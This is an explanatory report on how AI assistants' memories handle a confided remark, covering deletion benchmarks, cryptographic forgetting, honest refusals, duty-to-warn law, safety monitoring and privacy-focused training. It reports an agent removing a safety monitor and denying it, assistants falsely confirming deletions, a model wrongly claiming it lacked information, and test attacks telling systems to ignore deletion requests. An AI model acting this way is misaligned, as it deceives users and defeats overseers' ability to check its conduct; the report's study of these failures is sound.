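Retrieving only memories that closely resemble the question prevents this mixing, but it also makes the assistant miss helpful memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues raised the required similarity from 0% to 60%, average failures from mixing subjects fell from 50% to 0%, while failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Such a threshold would not protect Jonas either, because his remark closely resembles Priya's question.

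Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, tried a gentler change on the same benchmark. They gave the model all the memories but grouped them under headings such as health, employment and finance. With eleven fixed headings, failures from mixing subjects fell by an average of 5.7 percentage points across seven models, from about 56%. When a model could add headings, these failures fell by 8.8 points, and failures to use helpful memories fell from 23.3% to 20.7%. The benefit was smaller when the prompt already included an instruction to ignore unneeded memories; failures then fell from 28.1% to 25.4%.

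Dividing memory by subject therefore reduces leakage modestly and has little downside. But every memory remains in the model's context, so the headings indicate what is relevant without restricting access. Hannoon and colleagues also found that grouping may fail when a memory belongs to more than one subject. Jonas's remark belongs under both health and employment. If the system split it in two, the health heading might keep his depression out of a staffing plan, but his possible resignation would be under employment, where the model would look first.

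## Forgetting on request, and saying truthfully what is gone

Suppose Jonas regrets confiding in Maya and asks her to make sure her assistant has no record of what he said. She types "forget what Jonas told me", and the assistant says it has done so. That answer is true only if the assistant was able to delete every copy of the remark.

### Where a remark can survive

| Place | How Jonas's remark gets there | What can remove it |
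|---|---|---|
| Transcript or chat | The assistant transcribes the call, or Maya types an account of it | Deleting the chat or file |
| Memory entry | The assistant saves a detail for later | Deleting the entry |
| Summaries and profiles | The system merges the entry with others | Editing the summary, or rebuilding it without the remark |
| Search index | The system stores a numerical version of the text so that it can search by meaning | Rebuilding the index |
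| Backups | The provider copies its databases | The provider's deletion schedule |
| Safety and review copies | A filter flags the chat, or a reviewer reads it | The provider's deletion schedule |
| Model weights | The provider trains a model on the chat | Nothing that Maya or the assistant can do |

The search index is easy to overlook when deleting a conversation. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) points out that an attacker can largely recover a text from its numerical version, and that some popular indexes mark an item as deleted but leave it in the file.

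### What "forget that" reaches in current products

ChatGPT and Claude both let users delete a memory by asking for it in a chat. In ChatGPT, this stops the saved memory from personalising later answers, but the information stays in past conversations. The "Don't mention this again" option doesn't delete anything. OpenAI tells users who want to remove the information fully to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared it, then check the memory summary, archived chats, saved files and connected apps such as Gmail. If they delete only the memory, ChatGPT might learn the information again from the chat. Users can't confirm that it is gone by reading the memory summary, because the summary leaves out some of what ChatGPT can draw on.

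Deletion also takes time. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's account at once and from the company's systems within 30 days. The exceptions are chats OpenAI must keep for security or legal reasons and chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Deleting a chat does not delete files that ChatGPT saved separately, such as a transcript Maya uploaded.

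If Maya tells Claude to forget something, the change applies from her next conversation. If she only deletes the chat, Claude's memories of it remain, and she has to find and delete each one herself. Claude's older memory system, which some Enterprise customers still had in August 2026, removes deleted chats from its summary, but this can take up to 24 hours, and until then a new conversation could still draw on them. If Maya had allowed sensitive topics and then switched them off, Anthropic would remove the sensitive items already in memory.

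On its consumer plans, Anthropic deletes chats from its own storage within 30 days of the user deleting them. If its safety systems have flagged a chat as breaking the usage policy, it may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. A deleted chat will not be used to train future models, but deletion does not remove it from models already trained on it or from training runs already under way. On Anthropic's developer platform, where companies build their own assistants, deleting a memory does not delete its earlier versions.

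Google gave simpler instructions in August 2026, telling users to delete a past chat if they wanted Gemini to stop personalising answers from it. By late October, its privacy page also listed a "Memory summary" setting, so users may now have a second place to check. If the information came from an email in a connected app, deleting the email may take days to affect Gemini. If Maya had shared the chat, she would have to delete its public link separately. Deleting the chat also does not delete any copy that reviewers have read.

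### Testing whether memory systems forget

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a user asks an agent to forget something. Its benchmark, BEMULA, contains 135 such requests across 50 invented dialogues, each spread over several sessions.

| What the user wants forgotten | Requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 32 | A medical check-up in December 2024 |
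| Several facts together | 23 | A study plan and a cycling route |
| A whole category | 26 | All financial information |
| An inference | 13 | How long the user has lived at their address, which they never stated |
| A period of time | 20 | Everything around June 2024 |
| An outdated fact, with its replacement | 21 | A taste for Thai food, now Italian |

A system that never stored a fact would appear to forget it perfectly. To rule this out, Xie and colleagues made a second version of each dialogue, in which small talk replaced the request and the assistant's confirmation. A system earned credit for forgetting a fact only if it could still produce that fact after the version without the request. The 1,742 questions fall into five groups:

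- **Retention:** without the request, does the system know the fact?
- **Efficacy:** after the request, does it answer that the fact is unavailable?
- **Preservation:** does it still know three facts that nobody asked it to forget?
- **Relearning:** can it learn a new fact of the same kind?
- **Attack:** does it keep the fact back when someone asks indirectly, plays a role, tells it to ignore deletion requests, guesses at the answer or pieces it together from related facts?

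A system passed a request only if it correctly answered every question about that request and the three preservation questions for that dialogue. The team tested six memory systems, plus a setup in which the model read the whole history, with up to three language models each. The best combination, LangMem with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, passed 2 of 135 requests (1.5%). Sixteen of the 19 combinations passed none.

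This is a strict measure. A request involves about 15 questions on average, so a system that answered each one correctly 90% of the time would pass only about a fifth of the requests if its mistakes were independent. But the separate scores were also poor, as these results with GPT-5.6 Luna show.

| Memory system | Requested facts forgotten | Unrelated facts kept | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
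| Full history, no memory system | 26.8% | 73.3% | 27.6% |
| Search over past messages | 14.7% | 67.3% | 12.9% |
| LangMem | 37.9% | 20.0% | 25.6% |
| Mem0 | 8.5% | 80.0% | 4.7% |
| A-Mem | 33.0% | 59.3% | 24.7% |
| LightMem | 17.9% | 88.0% | 18.0% |
| SimpleMem | 16.1% | 82.7% | 18.7% |

Most of the systems left traces because they could not delete anything during a conversation. Simple search, for example, stored "please forget this" as one more message. Mem0 can delete facts, but with this model it forgot none of the single facts users asked it to forget, and an indirect question nearly always brought out the supposedly deleted information. Replacing an old fact with a new one worked much better on direct questions, but attacks often recovered the old fact.

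LangMem had the opposite problem and deleted facts that nobody had asked it to delete, including a user's street address. Its score of 20% on unrelated facts probably exaggerates this, because the scoring counts a fact that a system never stored as a failure. With GPT-5.6 Luna, LangMem knew only about half of the facts chosen for deletion even when nobody had asked it to delete them. With DeepSeek, it kept 74% of unrelated facts. DeepSeek reading the full history could not delete anything, but it often refused to answer. In 66 of its 81 failures on unrelated facts, it said it didn't have the information, although it was in the history.

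The scripted assistant confirmed the request in every dialogue, and almost all of those confirmations were wrong. This is a good reason not to let a model say it has deleted something just because a user asked.

The test used synthetic dialogues and did not include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or any system's delete button. Maya's request may also be harder than most of those in BEMULA. She identifies the information by its source, which is not one of the six types. A source can cover many entries, as can a category or a period of time, and those two types were the hardest in the test. If the memory system dropped the source when it saved "Jonas may resign", it cannot reliably identify Jonas as the source of that entry.

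### Deleting everything that came from a remark

A system can delete the copies that a model has written into other memories only if it knows where each memory came from. Ameur and colleagues planted 35 secrets, such as the code to a new apartment door, in long conversations and had a language model write summaries and facts after each session. The model copied the exact secret into at least one summary or fact in 14 of the 35 cases, and at least the secret's topic in 22.

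They then deleted the 35 original messages and gave an attacker every file and all the current encryption keys. With ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered something about all 35 secrets, partly because deleted text remained in unused parts of the database. Encrypting each entry separately and destroying the keys to the original messages reduced this to 22. Those 22 leaked through the model's own summaries and facts, which had their own keys.

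Their solution, Linera, records as a "parent" of each derived memory everything the model could read when it wrote that memory. It then builds the encryption keys from this family tree. In simplified form:

k(message) = F(S, t)

k(derived memory) = H(k(parent 1), …, k(parent m), F(S, t))

Here S is a master secret, t is the entry's label, and F and H are functions that produce keys. To forget a message, the system replaces S with a version that works for every label except the message's. Nobody can then compute the message's key, or the key of anything derived from it. Jonas's remark, the summary of the call and a team profile based on that summary would all become unreadable, even in backups, without anyone finding them. With this method, the attacker recovered none of the 35 secrets. The guarantee holds only if nobody kept the old master secret, so a provider that backed it up could still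 read everything.

The drawback is that Linera also erases memories that the forgotten message never influenced, because the model merely had it in view. If a memory draws on f messages and users forget a random share p of all messages, the memory survives with this probability:

P(survives) ≈ (1 − p)^f

If 1% of messages are forgotten, a memory based on 4 messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one based on 100 messages has a 37% chance. In the main test, each derived memory drew on an average of 167 messages, because the model also read older summaries. Forgetting 1% of the messages erased 74.8% of the derived memories.

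The main runs used a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. Ameur and colleagues repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter model, which copied 60 of the 71 secrets, more than the smaller model did. They also compared summaries of whole sessions with facts the model wrote from only four messages at a time. The answer score measures how closely the wording of the system's answers matches the correct answers.

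| Larger model | Whole sessions | Four messages at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Derived memories erased when users forget 1% of messages | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Answer score before forgetting | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score afterwards | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Answer score after rebuilding the lost memories | 27.9 | 31.8 |
| Planted secrets recovered | 0 of 71 | 0 of 71 |

Complete deletion therefore loses little other information when memories are written from a few messages at a time. Rebuilding recovers most of what is still lost, but it needs the rest of the original conversation, so a company that discards transcripts early to protect privacy could not do it. Even a model with 7 billion parameters is small by current standards, and a leading commercial model might copy secrets more or less often. That would change how much ordinary deletion leaves behind, but not the guarantee that complete deletion gives.

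Ameur and colleagues also tried Mem0's delete function. After they deleted every memory about three secrets, no active memory mentioned them, but all three were still in Mem0's files because it keeps the text of deleted memories in a history database by design. An assistant that checked only the active memories would have sincerely but wrongly told the user that nothing was left.

Tracking origins does not help the system forget information in model weights, in copies that left the system earlier, or in another message where someone repeated the same fact. If Maya described Jonas's situation again while planning cover for his projects, the system would have to forget that message as well.

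### When a court stops deletion

A court can also forbid a company to delete chats. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and in May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because the output might be evidence. The order covered temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. One user's complaint about the order drew more than a million views, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*.

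OpenAI told its users that the order did not change whether the company could train on their chats. The duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025. OpenAI then returned to its usual deletion schedule, but it still had to keep some of what it had already set aside.

OpenAI's rule is to erase deleted chats within 30 days unless it has a legal obligation to keep them. If ChatGPT had told a user that summer that a deleted chat would be gone in 30 days, without mentioning the exception, it would have been wrong and would have had no way to detect the error.

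Maya may have her own legal duty to keep Jonas's remark. If someone has told her to preserve records because of the complaint against her, and the remark could be relevant, she should ask her lawyer before deleting it. Until then, the assistant can stop using the remark without deleting it.

### What to tell Maya

A bad reply to "forget what Jonas told me" would be:

"Done! I've permanently deleted everything Jonas said about his depression and his plans to resign. Nobody will ever be able to see it."

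This repeats the secret and leaves a new copy in the chat. It also claims that the assistant deleted everything, which the assistant cannot know, and makes a promise about other people's copies that the assistant cannot keep. Even Tillman, who controlled his own computer, could not certify what remained in a provider's backups.

Before it replies, the assistant needs to settle what Maya means. Jonas has also told her about deadlines and holidays, and she probably wants to keep those. The assistant can stop using everything from the private part of the call at once, and ask only if it isn't clear where that part begins. It should then delete the entries, check the result in the system's own records, and write something like this:

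"I've deleted two saved memories from the private part of last week's call, and a line based on them in your team summary. I won't use them in new conversations. The call transcript is still in your history, and I could pick up the same information from it again unless you delete it too. I can't see backups or copies the provider keeps for safety or legal reasons, so I can't tell you whether any exist or when they'll be deleted."

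If the system does not confirm a deletion, the assistant should tell the user that it tried to delete the memory and does not know whether it worked. For something trivial, such as an old restaurant preference, "I've deleted that from memory, but it's still in this chat" is enough.

Unlike Mem0's history, the record of the deletion should not preserve the secret. It can hold the entry's number and the time of deletion. If Maya keeps the transcript, the system can mark where the private passage is, without describing its contents, so that it doesn't save the same details again.

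Maya will probably pass the answer on to Jonas, who can't check it. If she tells him "it's all gone", he may rely on a promise the assistant never made. The assistant could suggest a more accurate message for her to send once she has deleted the transcript: "I've deleted my assistant's notes and the transcript of our talk, but the company that runs it may keep copies for a while."

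## When a confidence conflicts with honesty or safety

Telling Maya truthfully what the assistant has deleted doesn't harm Jonas, but other honest answers could. Suppose the assistant refers Priya to each person's manager, but she then asks in the channel, "Do you know of anyone who is planning to leave?"

### Answering a direct question

If the assistant replied, "Not that I know of," it would mislead Priya, because she is asking about everything available to the assistant, including its stored memories. The reply would look true from the context of the model writing it, because the audience rule keeps Jonas's remark out of that context.

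The argument for lying is that a plain "no" protects Jonas best, because any other answer may make Priya wonder. Many people would tell this lie for a friend. But in *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok argues that a lie needs a justification that a truthful statement does not, and that anyone tempted to lie should first look for a truthful alternative. She adds that the excuse should be one that reasonable people would accept if the liar had to defend it in public. In *Secrets* (1982), she judges concealment less harshly, because some secrets need no defence.

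The lie to Priya does badly on the public test. If the company announced that its assistant says "no" whenever the truth would expose a confidence, Priya would learn nothing from a "no", even a true one. The lie protects Jonas better than silence only as long as people don't know that the assistant tells such lies. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that Claude talks to so many people that a lie which seems kind in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. A misleading truth, such as "Maya hasn't announced any departures", has the same fault, because the assistant would choose it to make Priya believe something false.

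Declining to answer is honest, but it can reveal the secret if the assistant declines only when it has one to keep. Suppose Priya thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody has told the assistant about leaving. This number and those in the table are invented. Bayes' rule gives the chance she should assign after a refusal.

| Refuses when it knows of someone | Refuses when it knows of nobody | Chance that it knows of someone, after a refusal |
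|---|---|---|
| Always | Never | 100% |
| Always | 10% of the time | 71% |
| Always | Always | 20% |

Only the policy in the last row reveals nothing to Priya. US government agencies use the same method, which lawyers call a Glomar response. The name comes from a 1970s case in which a journalist asked the CIA for records about its attempts to suppress reporting on the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had any. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of its rules for how its models should behave, took a similar approach to hidden instructions. If the model refused a user who probed for them, it was not supposed to confirm or deny anything about their contents.

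The assistant could tell Priya, "I don't answer questions about who might leave, whether or not I know anything. Their managers are the best people to ask." It should use the same words if she goes through the team name by name, since an extra apology for Jonas would single him out. If she asks who should lead a two-year project, it can compare people's skills but should not estimate how long any of them will stay. It can also mention a departure that somebody has already announced to the whole channel, if it adds the same two sentences.

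This policy makes the assistant less useful. Priya has a good reason to ask, and in many quarters the true answer would be that nobody has said anything. She will probably ask Maya next, but Maya can first ask Jonas what she may say. An open refusal also fits Anthropic's guidance. Askell and colleagues give the example of an airline's assistant that has instructions not to discuss the weather and tells customers it can't.

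### When the secret would help the assistant's own user

Now suppose the company has one assistant that works for everyone. In a private conversation, Jonas tells it that he has accepted another job and will leave in May. The next day, Maya asks it whether she should put him in charge of a two-year project.

A lawyer with two clients faces a similar conflict. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, lawyers may not reveal one client's confidences to help another. If keeping a confidence would seriously limit their advice to the other client, they usually have to stop representing at least one of them. According to the official comments, a lawyer who represents two people jointly can rarely continue if one of them asks the lawyer to hide something relevant from the other.

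Doctors have more room to weigh competing interests. In *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2020), a man with Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal condition, would not let his doctors tell his pregnant daughter about it. She had taken part in family therapy arranged by the same health service. The High Court in England held that the service had a duty to her to balance her interest in knowing against her father's confidentiality. She lost because the court found the decision not to tell her was within the range of reasonable professional judgement.

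A secretary normally works for one side. Under American agency law, summarised in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, agents have a duty to tell their principal facts the principal would want to know, unless this would violate a duty to someone else. If Maya's secretary overheard Jonas, the secretary might have to tell her what he said, but might not after properly promising him confidentiality.

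An assistant shared by Jonas and Maya is closest to the lawyer's position, because both of them rely on it as users. But while a lawyer cannot choose to forget what another client said, the system can keep Jonas's conversation from the model that advises Maya, so she gets the same advice she would get from an assistant that had never talked to him.

Maya could object that she may lose months of work because of this advice, even though the assistant has the information that would have prevented the mistake. She is right about the risk, but Jonas would not have told the assistant about the job if it reported to his manager. The company can at least warn all staff that the assistant may have information from colleagues that it will not use when helping them. Maya would then know not to treat its silence about Jonas as evidence that he is staying.

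On Maya's original call, Jonas was not a user. Askell and colleagues distinguish principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from other people, whose interests still matter. They want Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. Maya's assistant could therefore help her plan for Jonas's departure, but it could not trick him into revealing his leaving date.

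### The duty to protect and the crime-fraud exception

In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They did so briefly, then released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

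In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they conclude, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone. The majority wrote that the privilege protecting a patient's confidences ends when the public is in danger. Depending on the case, the therapist might have to warn the victim, tell the police or take some other step.

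Justice William Clark, dissenting, predicted that patients would avoid treatment or be less open with their therapists, leaving more dangerous people untreated. Professional bodies also told the court that therapists cannot reliably predict violence. California later limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Some evidence supports Clark's prediction. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that state laws requiring therapists to warn raised homicides by about 5%, although states that adopted such laws may have differed from the others in ways the study could not capture.

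Legal privilege has a different limit. Under the crime-fraud exception, it does not cover what clients tell a lawyer to get help with a continuing or future crime or fraud. If Maya told her own lawyer in confidence that she had shouted at a colleague, privilege would protect that admission, but it would not protect a request for help forging an email about the incident.

The exception lets a court obtain evidence, but it does not require the lawyer to report anyone. The American Bar Association's model rules separately allow lawyers to reveal what is necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. *Tarasoff* can even require a therapist to act.

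Unlike the therapist in *Tarasoff*, an assistant has no clinical training and cannot examine the person who made the threat. But the reason for limiting confidentiality still applies. If Jonas had told Maya that he was going to attack a named colleague, her promise of silence would not cover that, and the assistant should urge her to call the police and help her give them his exact words. In fact, Jonas threatened nobody, and depression alone is no reason to break a confidence.

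### When companies tell the police

The assistant could in principle contact the police itself, but for now Anthropic asks Claude to rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorisation, because its judgement is not yet good enough and mistakes could be serious (Askell et al.). That leaves the decision to the people using the assistant and the company that runs it.

OpenAI described its procedure for threats to others in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). When its systems detect a user who seems to be planning to harm others, they send the conversation to a small team of trained reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may inform the police. The company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

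In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence, and that employees had discussed alerting the Canadian police. OpenAI did not alert them because it judged that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent threat. After the shooting, it told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria and would have referred the account to the police under the new ones.

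Google's general policy on government requests lets it share information if it reasonably believes that this can prevent someone's death or serious physical harm, with bomb threats and school shootings among its examples. Anthropic's privacy policy, as Judge Rakoff read it in *Heppner*, allowed some disclosures to the authorities even without a subpoena. US law permits but does not require communications providers to disclose messages in an emergency that threatens life, so the companies have a good deal of freedom to set their own thresholds for disclosure.

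An example with invented numbers shows why the threshold matters. Suppose that 100 out of 100 million conversations contain a real plan to kill someone. An automated filter catches 90 of them and also flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations, or about 100,000. Human reviewers then decide which flagged conversations to send to the police.

| Reviewers' standard | Real plans referred | Harmless conversations referred | Share of referrals that are real | Real plans missed |
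|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% | 19 |
| Loose | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 10 |

Even strict reviewers, who reject 99% of false alarms, would be wrong about more than nine in ten of the people they refer. Under the loose standard, reviewers would catch nine more real plans but also send the police to 4,000 more innocent people, about 444 for each additional plan.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm on each side. If q is the probability that a threat is real, H is the harm that a referral would prevent if it is, and F is the harm of referring an innocent person, the company should refer the case when:

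q × H > (1 − q) × F

If preventing a killing matters 1,000 times as much as avoiding a false referral, this favours referral whenever q is above about 0.1%. The extra referrals under the loose standard pass that test, since 9 of the 4,009, or about 0.2%, are real plans. But F can be large, because armed officers may arrive at the home of someone in a mental health crisis, or someone who was writing a crime novel. Clark's worry also applies, since people who expect a police visit may stop talking about violent thoughts to anyone who could calm them down. H is also smaller than it looks if the police can do little with a vague threat, as happened with Poddar.

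Memory can make these mistakes more likely. If a system has condensed a user's outline for a story into "planning an attack on a school", a reviewer who sees only that entry will mistake the story for a real plan. Reviewers should read the original words before calling the police. They should also check who said them, because if Maya's assistant transcribed a threat that Jonas made, suspicion would fall on her account.

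### Whether "off the record" can bind safety monitoring

If Jonas asks the assistant to keep something off the record, he may expect that the company that runs the assistant will not see it either. One argument for meeting that expectation is that people are less candid when they know strangers may read their words, and those who most need to talk may be the first to stop. Companies can also misuse data they collect for safety purposes. Other services manage with less access. The messaging app Signal, for example, encrypts conversations so that its operator cannot read them.

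A phrase that switched off monitoring would be most useful to people planning harm, who would learn to say it first. Monitoring also checks the assistant's own conduct. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). If an assistant could promise secrecy from its developer, a faulty one could use that promise to hide its mistakes.

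Anthropic and OpenAI both put oversight first. Askell and colleagues rank not undermining appropriate human oversight above Claude's other values during the current period of AI development, even when Claude is confident it is right. OpenAI's revised Model Spec of October 2026 requires GPT to cooperate with monitoring and correction by authorised people. It forbids GPT to conceal relevant information from them, directly or indirectly. This rule has the highest level of authority, and no instruction in a conversation can override it, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the new version with the previous one.

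The case against keeping secrets from the developer is stronger, at least while companies cannot reliably tell whether their models behave well, but it justifies only monitoring for safety. A reviewer who checks Jonas's conversation for threats has no reason to pass on his plans, and the company should not use what it finds for advertising. Priya also could not get the remark by calling her question oversight. Askell and colleagues point out that supporting oversight does not mean doing whatever individual users ask, and Priya wants to supervise her staff, not the AI.

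The assistant should therefore never say "this stays between us" when someone else could review the conversation. It could tell Jonas, "I won't bring this up with your colleagues. The company that runs me may check conversations for safety, and your employer may have access too." He might then choose to say less, and he is entitled to decide this before he speaks.

### What the behaviour documents cover

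OpenAI added a section on context to the Model Spec in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it explains how the model should use conversations and memories to understand what people want. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German guide for workplace teams, quotes the rule that GPT "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". GPT has to weigh the benefit of using context against the risk that the information is out of date, misunderstood or unsuitable for the audience. It must distinguish what users said from what it inferred, and must not claim that something was saved or deleted unless it knows that it was.

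The Spec also uses the term contextual integrity. In its example, a user who once told GPT that she was pregnant later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues, and the draft must not reveal the pregnancy. This is right, but the case is easy because the secret is the user's own and the message does not need it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. Jonas's remark would be a more useful example because the secret belongs to someone other than the user and bears directly on Priya's question.

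Another of the new rules could work against him. KIberblick reports that GPT should answer questions about how it used context completely and correctly. The rule works well when Maya asks in private why the assistant recommended training a second person on each project. But if Priya asked in the shared channel whether a memory had led the assistant to leave anything out, a complete answer would expose the confidence. The duty to explain needs the same limit as the duty to answer, so the assistant should again give its standing reply.

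It is also unclear how much say Maya has over Jonas's information. The revised Spec requires explicit and specific permission for side effects that harm other people beyond what social norms accept. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI moved the principle on side effects from the highest level to one that users can override. Maya might therefore be able to authorise a message that reveals Jonas's plans. But OpenAI also now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information when explaining the purpose of its highest-level rules, which suggests that she might not be able to.

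Anthropic's constitution says much less about memory. It asks Claude to make the memories it writes for itself clear and respectful, with any approvals easy to verify. If a note said "Jonas agreed that Maya may tell Priya", someone could then check whether he had. But the constitution leaves to Claude's judgement whether to store a third party's confidence at all, and how long a promise of silence lasts. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to fixed rules, though they accept that rules make sense where mistakes are serious or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. Confidences fit that description, since one disclosure breaks them and Priya can keep rephrasing her question.

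Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. A model must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. For Priya's question, this would favour an incomplete staffing forecast over one that hints at what the assistant may not say. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but planned to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

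OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it says it wants models to use good judgement where their instructions do not address a situation. This is often the case when someone other than the user shares a confidence, because the person who set the condition is usually absent when the assistant has to interpret it.

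## Training a model to keep confidences

The audience rule does not protect Jonas when Maya, alone with the assistant, asks for a staffing update to send to Priya. His privacy then depends on what the model has learned. It must recognise that he spoke in confidence, even if he used no set phrase to say so. If it also manages the memory, it must choose what to store. It must leave his plans out of the update while still writing something Priya can use.

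Developers can train this behaviour with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The simplest score would deduct a point for each private fact an answer reveals. An empty answer would then earn the best possible score, so the model would learn to refuse. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a similar result with a different training method. A small model trained only to withhold unsuitable information disclosed less but also left out more of what its tasks required. The score therefore also has to give credit for sharing what a task needs.

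### Reasoning about context before answering

Lan, Inan and Abdelnabi (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, built a reward of this kind. They told models to reason, before answering, about whether sharing each available fact was necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate, and then used reinforcement learning to improve the results.

GPT-4 wrote the training data in stages. It started from random combinations of a format (email or chat), a domain such as healthcare or work, and a transmission principle. It expanded each combination into a short scenario with a task, a sender, a recipient, and two lists, one of information the task required and one of information the principle restricted. Finally, it invented names and facts, mixed the two lists together under neutral headings, and chose a keyword to represent each fact.

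One principle, consent, covers information about a third person who has not agreed to its release. In an example close to Jonas's situation, a professor writes to a colleague about ways to engage students and must not name the students involved. The confidentiality principle is less relevant than its name suggests, because it covers information unrelated to the task, not promises to keep something secret.

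The reward for an answer is:

R = |A_present| / |A| − |D_present| / |D|

A is the set of required keywords, D is the set of restricted keywords, and "present" marks those that appear in the answer. An answer in the wrong format scores −1. An answer with every required keyword and half the restricted ones scores 0.5. An answer in the right format scores 0 if it is empty or includes every keyword from both sets, so the model is not rewarded for withholding everything or sharing everything. For each task, the model writes several answers, and training makes those that score above their group's average more likely.

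*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a dissertation that includes this work, gives the results on 73 examples not used in training. Each cell shows the share of answers before and after training.

| Model | No restricted keywords | All required keywords | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.9% → 75.0% | 62.5% → 67.2% | 29.7% → 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 51.6% → 78.1% | 67.2% → 64.1% | 37.5% → 50.0% |
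| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9% → 79.7% | 64.3% → 79.7% | 38.1% → 62.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.8% → 89.1% | 67.3% → 82.8% | 24.5% → 73.4% |

With so few examples, differences of a few points mean little, but the gains in the last column are large. They also carried over in part to PrivacyLens, an existing test in which assistants use tools such as email in situations involving sensitive information. Qwen2.5 7B leaked in 50.3% of cases originally, 44.8% with the reasoning prompt alone and 33.7% after training, and it was about as helpful as before. On another existing test, the same model wrote meeting summaries that had to leave out a secret. The share that omitted something the participants needed rose from 10% to 15%, while the share that revealed the secret fell from 80% to 30%, which is still too high for Maya to rely on the assistant.

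It is unclear how well the method works on newer models. *It Takes Two* found almost no gain for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on the original kind of test. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried the same reward on Qwen3 8B and nearly doubled the model's share of acceptable replies on a different test. The two teams tuned the training differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

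Tamber and colleagues also found faults in the reward. In 5.1% of the 729 examples, the required and restricted lists overlap, so the reward can credit and penalise the same words. More seriously, keyword matching cannot detect a paraphrase. If the restricted keyword were "resign", a model could write that Jonas "may not be with us in June" without being penalised.

### Learning from people's judgements

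*PrivacyAlign* replaces the keyword lists with human judgements. Language models generated 1,350 scenarios in which an assistant has tools and stored memories, and the team kept only those in which an assistant leaked something. The team then recruited 599 people online to compare two replies to each scenario. Participants marked whether each reply leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task needed, chose the better reply and explained why.

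In one scenario, an aid worker asks the assistant to email a logistics officer a list of households that need extra food. One reply gives names, family sizes and registration numbers, while the other adds medical notes about malnourished children. All three people who judged the pair preferred the reply without the notes.

Tamber and colleagues turned these judgements into a reward in two ways. They trained a reward model to predict people's preferences and the leaks they would mark. They also tried an untrained judge, a language model that reads what people wrote about the two original replies before it compares new replies to the same task. The model in training writes four replies, the reward model or judge scores every pair from −2 to +2, and each reply's reward is its average margin over the other three. To discourage near-empty replies, the team subtracts up to 4 points from any reply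 less than half the average length of the original two.

The table shows results on 200 new scenarios, using a prompt with no special privacy instructions.

| Model and training | Leaked | Omitted something needed | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, original | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| with the keyword reward | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| with the trained reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
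| with the judge that reads people's comments | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| with the keyword reward | 42.9% | 54.2% | 25.7% |
| with the trained reward model | 46.8% | 59.3% | 18.4% |
| with the judge that reads people's comments | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.5, no added training | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |

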